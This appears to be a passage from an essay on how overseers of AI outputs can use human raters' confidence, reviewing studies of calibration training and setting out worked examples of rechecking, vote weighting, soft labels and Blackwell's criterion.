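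These samples were far larger than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's, so the null result deserves weight, but the training was also different. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees saw graphs based on 200 answers each, and a person explained the graphs to them. But a human trainer may not be essential. In an exploratory study, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2024), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football. Less than 30 minutes with the more challenging version of the app modestly improved their calibration.

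Koriat and colleagues improved calibration without feedback by having people list reasons for and against both possible answers before choosing one. Among the 68 people in the analysis, calibration error fell from 0.022 to 0.005 and overconfidence from 9.1 to 2.8 points. Resolution rose from 0.009 to 0.018, but the increase was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, writing one reason against the chosen answer cut calibration error from 0.015 to 0.009, while writing one reason in its favour made almost no difference. The method is attractive when there is no answer key, although the full version took about three minutes per question.

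### Can training teach resolution?

Stone and Opel compared performance and environmental feedback directly. They showed 84 students with little knowledge of art history 100 slides of artworks, and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The students then split into three groups for 45 minutes. One group received individual calibration graphs and advice, particularly about avoiding extreme numbers. Another heard a 30-minute lecture on the periods and practised on 20 slides. The third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. These are the results for the hard half of the slides:

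| Training | Overconfidence, before and after | Resolution, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration graph and advice | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Art-history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| None | 18.8 → 16.8 points | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |

The graphs reduced overconfidence but did not improve resolution. The lecture improved resolution but did not reduce overconfidence, which rose from 4 to 11 points on the easy slides. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture taught clear-cut rules, which led people to think they had learned more than they had. They conclude that calibration and resolution are separate skills that need separate training.

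The lecture made students better at dating art, but it may not have taught them which of their verdicts were wrong. Stone and Opel scored students' confidence that a work came from the later period, which corresponds to scoring raters' confidence that an AI output is correct. By the earlier formula for balanced cases, resolution on that event includes (accuracy − 0.5)². The rise in accuracy from 57% to 71% adds about 0.041 to this term, slightly more than the whole gain in resolution of 0.038. The same rough calculation accounts for the lecture group's gain on the easy slides. There is no sign in these averages that students' confidence distinguished their right verdicts from their wrong ones any better after the lecture.

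In *Performance feedback improves the resolution of confidence judgments*, Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) gave people general knowledge tests over four weeks, along with either a detailed statistical breakdown of their results on the previous test or no feedback. Feedback improved resolution but not calibration, the opposite of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's result.

Stone and Opel suspect that the way the study measured resolution produced this gain. People wrote their own answers, and the analysis left out the questions they skipped, more than a third of the total, so there were few answers per person. Feedback may have made people anxious about being judged and led them to use more levels of confidence, which raises estimated resolution even if they know no more. For example, a rater with 40 verdicts who is right 70% of the time gains about 0.01 in estimated resolution from using two extra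 levels at random. Stone and Opel also cite a football study by Benson and Önkal that used the same measure of resolution as Sharp and colleagues. In that study, feedback on calibration improved people's calibration, but feedback on resolution produced no improvement.

Baranski and Petrusic found that outcome feedback raised resolution on difficult visual tasks but had no effect on calibration. This evidence is harder to dismiss because people got feedback after every trial and could learn which kinds of judgment tended to go wrong. Such lessons can apply to later trials because perceptual experiments often repeat similar stimuli many times. Learning the answer to one trivia question helps little with the next, which may be why Pulford and Colman found no effect of outcome feedback when 150 students answered 20 such questions.

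Even in visual tasks, outcome feedback doesn't affect calibration consistently. Petrusic and Baranski (1997), in *Context, Feedback, and the Calibration and Resolution of Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, found that feedback improved calibration when most judgments were hard and worsened it when most were easy.

The conflict therefore seems to come partly from measurement and partly from what the feedback contains. A calibration graph shows people that their 90% is too high, but it doesn't help them judge the next item. To raise resolution, people need information that distinguishes one item from another, such as the typical signs of a faulty AI output. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, AI explanations raised resolution when their wording matched the model's confidence. An overseer who tries such training should score the rater's own verdicts and keep the number of confidence levels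 fixed. Otherwise, a gain in accuracy or a change in how people use the scale could be mistaken for better self-knowledge.

### Learning caution from an AI system

The blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested whether people can learn calibration just by seeing an AI system's probabilities. After studying 40 example cells, the 300 novices went through three phases:

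1. They judged 100 cells and saw the true answer after each one.
2. They judged another 100 and saw the AI system's prediction after each one.
3. They judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback, for a chance at a $4 bonus that was higher the lower their Brier score.

Three groups of 100 participants saw predictions from the same image classifier, which was about 94% accurate. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate classifier because it had learned from human probability judgments. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, more than 80% of which were either at most 10% or at least 90%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

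The researchers compared 100 judgments per person from the first phase with 120 from the last, using five bins. In the last column, a linear-in-log-odds slope of 1 means that people's probabilities are neither too extreme nor too cautious:

| AI display | Calibration error | Resolution | Accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70% → 74% | 0.29 → 0.55 |
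| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69% → 72% | 0.28 → 0.28 |
| Categories only | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67% → 70% | 0.29 → 0.33 |

Calibration improved only in the group that saw the cautious display, although that display was the worse calibrated of the two. Ignoring the small shift, a slope of 0.29 means that when people in this group said 90%, the true chance was about 65%. By the last phase, the true chance when they said 90% was about 77%, so their confidence was still too extreme, but much less so.

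The group's gain in resolution was larger than the other groups' by 0.006 (95% interval −0.003 to 0.014) and 0.008 (−0.001 to 0.017). Both intervals include zero, but the experiment doesn't rule out a small advantage. The rise in accuracy from 70% to 74% could account for the group's whole gain in resolution, by the same formula as in the art-history study.

The researchers infer that people learned only a general level of certainty. To test this, they recalibrated each person's judgments separately in the first and last phases. If someone had moved every probability towards 50% by the same rule, recalibration would undo the change, and the corrected probabilities would be no more spread out in the last phase than in the first. If the person had learned to tell easy cells from hard ones, the spread would grow. It grew only slightly, and about equally in all three groups, including the one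 that never saw a probability. This method compares the whole distribution, which matters because two sets of judgments with equal resolution can lead to different decisions. The analysis supports the inference less strongly than the main comparison does, because the researchers did not plan it in advance and judged the result from graphs without a statistical test.

The recalibrated display probably failed because it gave the novices the wrong level of confidence to copy. Near-certainty suited a system that was right 94% of the time, but the novices were right about 70% of the time and their confidence was already too extreme. An overseer who makes an AI system's displayed confidence more accurate could therefore stop it from improving the raters' own calibration. The experiment covered one visual task and tested people in the same session, so it doesn't show whether the caution would last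 or carry over to other kinds of judgment.

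## Which property each oversight decision needs

An overseer can use a rater's confidence in at least five ways, and each needs something different from the numbers:

| Use of confidence | What the confidence needs |
|---|---|
| Rechecking a fixed number of verdicts | Lower confidence on wrong verdicts than on right ones |
| Rechecking every verdict below a fixed confidence | Resolution, and calibration near the cutoff |
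| Weighting the votes of several raters | Numbers that mean the same thing from every rater |
| Training an AI model on graded labels | Calibration of the final label, and resolution |
| Estimating the error rate of a batch | An average that matches overall accuracy |

The calculations for rechecks assume that a recheck always finds a mistake.

### Rechecking a fixed number of verdicts

Suppose an overseer has time to recheck 100 of a rater's 200 verdicts, and raters A and B each made 60 mistakes. A's confidence doesn't help the overseer choose which verdicts to recheck, so rechecking 100 at random finds 30 mistakes on average and leaves 30. With B, the overseer rechecks the 100 verdicts that B gave with 80% confidence, finds 50 mistakes and leaves 10.

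B's miscalibration does no harm here because only the order of the ratings matters. It can do harm when both raters share one recheck budget. Suppose the overseer can recheck 200 of the 400 verdicts and starts with those that have the lowest stated confidence. All 200 rechecks go to A's verdicts at 70%, and all of B's 60 mistakes remain. If the overseer first recalibrates B's 80% ratings to 50%, those verdicts are rechecked first, which catches 50 mistakes. The other 100 rechecks go to A's verdicts and catch about 30 more, so about 40 mistakes remain instead of 60.

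A higher AUC doesn't guarantee a better result at every budget. Suppose Rater C also gets 140 of 200 verdicts right, but gives 100% confidence on 40 verdicts, all of them right, and 60% on the other 160, of which 100 are right. C's AUC is 0.64, compared with 0.74 for B. Rechecking the 100 least confident verdicts leaves about 22 mistakes for C and 10 for B. Rechecking 160 leaves none for C and an average of four for B. An overseer who knows the budget should count how many mistakes would have been caught by rechecking that many of each rater's least confident verdicts.

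### Rechecking below a fixed confidence

Suppose an undetected mistake carries a loss of 1 and a recheck carries a loss of 0.25. These are the losses from the earlier example on regret, divided by four, so a recheck is again worthwhile when a verdict has less than a 75% chance of being right.

| Confidence used | Rechecks | Mistakes left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 200 | 0 | 50 |
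| Rater B as stated | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Rater B recalibrated | 100 | 10 | 35 |

A's cost of 50 is no better than the overseer could do from the base rate alone, since 70% is below the cutoff and the overseer would recheck everything. B's stated confidence leads to a worse result than no confidence ratings, but once recalibrated it saves 15.

The overseer misses B's ten mistakes at 100% confidence with or without recalibration, and also missed them when 100 rechecks were available. Finding them would take another 100 rechecks, which would cost 25 to save 10. Those rechecks are worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than ten times as much as a recheck. A mistake could easily cost that much when a rater marks a dangerous output as safe, so an overseer may need a stricter cutoff for some kinds of verdict.

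The value of B's confidence depends on the price of a recheck:

| Price of a recheck | Rater A | Rater B as stated | Rater B recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 60 | 35 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The overseer should recheck every verdict when the price of a recheck is 0.05 and none when it is 0.60, whatever confidence the rater reports. B's ability to sort verdicts saves money only when the price is between 0.10 and 0.50.

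With a single cutoff, calibration matters only where it moves a group of verdicts across that cutoff. If B said 76% instead of 80% on the weaker group, the calibration error would fall from 0.050 to 0.039, but the cost would still be 60. At 74%, the calibration error would be only slightly lower, at 0.034, but the cost would drop to 35. An overseer with one fixed cutoff can learn more from the accuracy of the groups on either side of it than from the overall calibration error.

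A cutoff on uncalibrated numbers also makes the workload hard to predict, whereas a fixed number of rechecks at least lets the overseer control it. *Beyond Accuracy* compares eight setups of the AI model GPT-4o for sorting 1,200 questions from the UK parliament into 21 topics. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every output with a score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of outputs in one setup and 41.0% in another. These were uncalibrated AI scores, and some came from a point in the text before the model's final answer.

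### Two judges with equal resolution

Calibration error and resolution together don't determine which judge is more useful. The supplement to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gives a medical example of two judges who tie on both but suit different decisions. The example works equally well for judges who estimate the probability that an AI output is faulty.

Suppose half of the outputs are faulty. The first judge says 0% for a sixth of them, 50% for two-thirds and 100% for the remaining sixth. The second says 21.1% for half and 78.9% for the other half (exactly 1/2 minus and plus 1/√12). Both are perfectly calibrated, and their resolutions are equal:

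First judge: 1/6 × (0 − 1/2)² + 2/3 × (1/2 − 1/2)² + 1/6 × (1 − 1/2)² = 1/12

Second judge: (1/√12)² = 1/12

An overseer rechecks an output when the chance of a fault is above a threshold equal to the price of a recheck, with a missed fault again costing 1. For 600 outputs, the results are:

| | First judge (three levels) | Second judge (two levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1/4: rechecks | 500 | 300 |
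| Threshold 1/4: faults missed | 0 | 63 |
| Threshold 1/4: total cost | 125 | 138 |
| Threshold 1/2: rechecks | 100 | 300 |
| Threshold 1/2: faults missed | 200 | 63 |
| Threshold 1/2: total cost | 250 | 213 |

When the burden of a recheck is small, the first judge is better because the overseer can safely skip the outputs that judge gave a 0% chance of a fault. When that burden is half the harm of a missed fault, most of the first judge's ratings are useless because they fall exactly on the threshold, where rechecking an output is no better or worse than skipping it.

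### Blackwell's criterion

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell gave a condition for when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. When there are only two outcomes, an overseer can check it by recalibrating both raters and computing this for every threshold t:

V(t) = Σ wₖ × max(aₖ − t, 0)

As before, wₖ is the share of verdicts in group k and aₖ is the share of those that are right. V(t) is the average gain from accepting only the groups whose accuracy is above t, compared with rechecking everything. If two raters have the same overall accuracy and V(t) for one is never below V(t) for the other, the first is at least as useful for every decision. V(t) is a straight line between one group's accuracy and the next, so the overseer needs to compare only at those values and at 0 and 100%. These are the most informative ones for the three raters:

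| Threshold | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 62.5% | 0.075 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |

B is never worse than A and sometimes better, so a recalibrated B is the safer choice whatever the costs. At the earlier cutoff of 75%, B's V(t) is 0.075, which gives the saving of 15 over 200 verdicts.

In other words, B's corrected confidence must be a mean-preserving spread of A's. B splits A's single 70% group into one at 90% and one at 50%, and the average stays at 70%.

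Neither B nor C is better for every decision, so Blackwell's criterion doesn't rank one above the other. C is better when the cutoff is above about 83%, because it has a group of verdicts that are always right. The overseer has to know the costs to choose between them.

### A test with AI confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a cutoff rule at Google DeepMind on a realistic oversight task. They judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI rater with a search engine also judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common answer, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that answer.

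The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, individual people on 75.1%, and a majority vote of about five or six people on 80.6%. The researchers used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority otherwise, which raised accuracy to 89.3%.

People judged only 280 sentences under this rule. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, a gain of about 30 sentences. The human majority was worse than the AI overall, but it only had to be better on the sentences it received. The AI's low confidence isn't enough reason to pass an item to people, because some items are hard for everyone.

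Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain is probably somewhat exaggerated. But a range of cutoffs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. Jain and colleagues credit the result partly to the AI's fairly good calibration, although a cutoff chosen this way needs only a useful ranking of the sentences by confidence. Halving every confidence and the cutoff would have sent the same 280 sentences to people.

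Overall accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the human judges were shown search results and quotations that the AI had selected, and their majority vote decided the low-confidence sentences. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong. In a later round, after the raters had had more practice, quotations no longer gave a significant improvement.

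The confidence in this study came from an AI system, so the result doesn't show that routing on human confidence would work. People in the study could answer "can't confidently assess", but the researchers counted that as a wrong answer and didn't use it to send the sentence elsewhere. Carro and colleagues came closer to testing this. Accuracy rose when they kept only the more confident human verdicts, but they dropped the others instead of sending them to a better judge. Human confidence may also be a weaker guide, since people who judged AI answers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had an AUC of only about 0.6.

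### Weighting the votes of several raters

When several raters judge the same output, an overseer can give more weight to the confident ones. Suppose correct and incorrect outputs are equally common, the raters make independent mistakes, and each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of output. The best method is then to add up the log-odds that each vote is right, counting votes for "correct" as positive and votes for "incorrect" as negative.

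Suppose Rater A calls an output "incorrect" with 70% confidence and Rater B calls it "correct" with 80% confidence. In log-odds, A's vote counts −0.85 and B's +1.39, which together give a 63% probability that the output is correct. But B is right only half the time when reporting 80% confidence. After recalibration, B's vote counts zero and the probability that the output is correct falls to 30%.

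B's votes at 100% do even more damage, because their log-odds are infinite and outweigh the votes of any number of other raters. Recalibrated to 90%, each of these votes has log-odds of 2.20, so three opposing votes from raters like A (2.54 in total) would outweigh it.

A good AUC for each rater doesn't help with this problem, because AUC doesn't measure whether one rater's 80% means the same as another's. Rater A's constant 70% is the right weight for A's votes, although it has no resolution. Differences in accuracy between raters are useful here even if no rater can tell which of their own verdicts are wrong.

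*Improving Crowdsourcing-Based Image Classification Through Expanded Input Elicitation and Machine Learning* warns that self-reported confidence predicts accuracy in some cases, but that using it can worsen the combined result in many others. Confidence weighting can also combine human judgments with those of AI systems, as in Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. The confidence numbers need to be comparable there too.

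If raters share a bias, adding more of them may make the result worse. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into blasts and other cells. When only 10% of the cells were blasts, students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. If three independent voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time.

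### Training an AI model on graded labels

A graded label, also called a soft label, is a probability such as 0.7 instead of a yes or no. A model trained on such labels learns to reproduce roughly the average label for similar items. Random errors in the labels tend to cancel, but a consistent bias carries over to the model. The labels therefore need to be calibrated as probabilities of the event the model will predict, such as the output being correct.

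Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the images to be labelled. Some people answered yes or no, and others gave the probability of a blast. The platform mixed in images with known answers, and the researchers used those to recalibrate each person's probabilities with the linear-in-log-odds model. They then averaged nine people's answers to make each label.

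These are the results when blasts also made up 20% of the images with known answers. A miss is a blast whose label is below 50%.

| Label | Share of blasts missed |
|---|---|
| One person's yes or no, or stated probability | 35–40% |
| One person's recalibrated probability | about 60% |
| Share of nine people who said yes | 28% |
| Average of nine recalibrated probabilities | about 55% |
| The same average, recalibrated again | about 9% |

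Recalibrating each person made the misses worse. This is expected when the event is rare and the evidence weak, because a calibrated person will seldom give a probability above 50%. An overseer who wanted to catch more blasts from one person's probabilities could use a cutoff below 50%.

Averaging then creates a new calibration error. Suppose 20% of cells are blasts, and two calibrated people, whose judgments are independent given the cell's true type, each give a cell a 40% chance of being one. Each has seen evidence for a blast, and their combined evidence implies a probability of 64%, but the average is still 40%. In the experiment, about 75% of the cells with an average label between 29% and 43% were blasts. Recalibrating the average moved many of these labels above 50%, while the false alarm rate stayed at about 3%.

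Image classifiers trained on the twice-recalibrated labels also missed the fewest blasts and were by far the best calibrated, although every classifier was less well calibrated than the labels it trained on. Making blasts half of the images with known answers was a simpler change that also helped. People's errors then split more evenly between misses and false alarms, even though blasts were still rare among the other images.

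The results come from one visual task, and only the top 12 people in each contest won money. Such prizes can reward gambling on extreme numbers, so recalibration may have corrected larger errors than it would with ordinary raters.

The first recalibration has to be done separately for each person because people's biases differ widely, as Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*. The second corrects the average, so an overseer who makes graded labels should test the final label against known answers, even if every rater is already calibrated.

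*Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems* reports that models trained on recalibrated graded labels were more accurate and agreed better with experts, but that there was a trade-off between a model's calibration and its match with human uncertainty. One of these models supplied the cautious probabilities in the later experiment with 300 novices.

All of this assumes that each item has one right answer. *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree, the concept itself may be ambiguous, and a model should then learn the spread of their labels as the ground truth. This is plausible for questions such as whether a joke is offensive, where recalibrating everyone towards a single official answer would remove information. It's much less plausible for arithmetic. The argument also concerns disagreement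 between people, which isn't the same as the doubt each person states. Ten raters may split six to four while all are certain, or all choose the same answer with 60% confidence.

### Estimating the error rate of a batch

An overseer can estimate how many verdicts in a batch are wrong by subtracting each verdict's confidence from one and adding up the results. For Rater A this gives 200 × 0.3 = 60, which is correct. For Rater B it gives 100 × 0 + 100 × 0.2 = 20, a third of the true number.

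Estimating how many mistakes a rater made requires only that their average confidence match their overall accuracy, which Yates calls calibration-in-the-large. The rater from the first section said 90% and 60% but was right 75% of the time in both groups. Their confidence would give an exact estimate of 50 mistakes in 200, even though they were miscalibrated at both levels.

However, confidence has to match accuracy on the particular batch. If A is right on only half of legal items, as in the earlier example of arithmetic and law, then A's constant 70% confidence predicts 30 mistakes in a batch of 100 legal items, but there are 50.

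An overseer who can check a random sample doesn't need confidence to estimate the error rate. In a large batch with 70% accuracy, checking 100 verdicts gives an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Confidence can make the estimate slightly more precise if the overseer takes the average confidence of the whole batch and corrects it by the average gap between confidence and outcome in the sample. Using A's confidence leaves the standard error at 4.6 points. Using B's recalibrated confidence lowers it to about 4.1 points, equivalent to checking about 24 more verdicts. Using B's original confidence lowers it to about 4.2 points, because the sample corrects the overconfidence and B's confidence still explains some of the variation in outcomes.

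### The dispute over priority

Researchers disagree about which property deserves the most attention. Yates complained in 1982 that research usually emphasised calibration, perhaps at the expense of more important aspects of forecasting, such as telling cases apart.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* takes nearly the opposite position and calls better human calibration a high priority for AI development and for people working with AI. It cites 2024 work by Shuai Ma and colleagues, in which better-calibrated people relied on AI help more selectively and did better with it. It also cites an experiment that Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) first reported in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*.

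In that experiment, 732 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. The researchers randomly chose some participants to see an AI system's estimate on half of the photographs. They measured ability as accuracy without the AI, and calibration as the gap between average confidence and that accuracy. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 20% more from the AI's help. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most.

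The likely explanation is that overconfident people overrule a good AI estimate too often, while underconfident people give up their own better judgment. However, Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned the AI's help, not people's calibration, so some other trait of well-calibrated people may account for part of the difference. They also mainly measure whether people are calibrated on average, and someone could be calibrated on average without knowing which of their answers were wrong. They report similar results with other definitions, including one that measures calibration separately at different levels of confidence.

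These findings are compatible with Yates's complaint because they concern a different decision. When a person has to choose on the spot whether to follow an AI system, nobody can correct their confidence first, so miscalibration leads directly to bad choices. An overseer who collects verdicts and acts on them later can recalibrate the numbers with a suitable answer key, but can't add resolution. Yates's emphasis on resolution is therefore the better guide for choosing which raters to keep, provided the overseer does recalibrate. Without an answer key, calibration matters much more because nobody can correct the raters' confidence afterward.

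The supplement with the two equal judges supports a third position, that no single summary is enough and the whole distribution of recalibrated confidence matters. Its example proves this in principle, but a distribution is hard to estimate from one person's record. If Rater B had only 40 checked verdicts, 20 would be at 100% confidence. On average, two of those 20 would be wrong, but anywhere from zero to four errors would be unsurprising, and that variation could easily change whether B or C looked better at a high cutoff.

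An overseer who knows what a recheck and a mistake each cost can avoid most of this difficulty by calculating each rater's total cost at the cutoff those costs imply, using verdicts held out from the recalibration. If the costs are uncertain, the overseer can plot V(t) over the plausible cutoffs and look for a rater who does well across the whole range.
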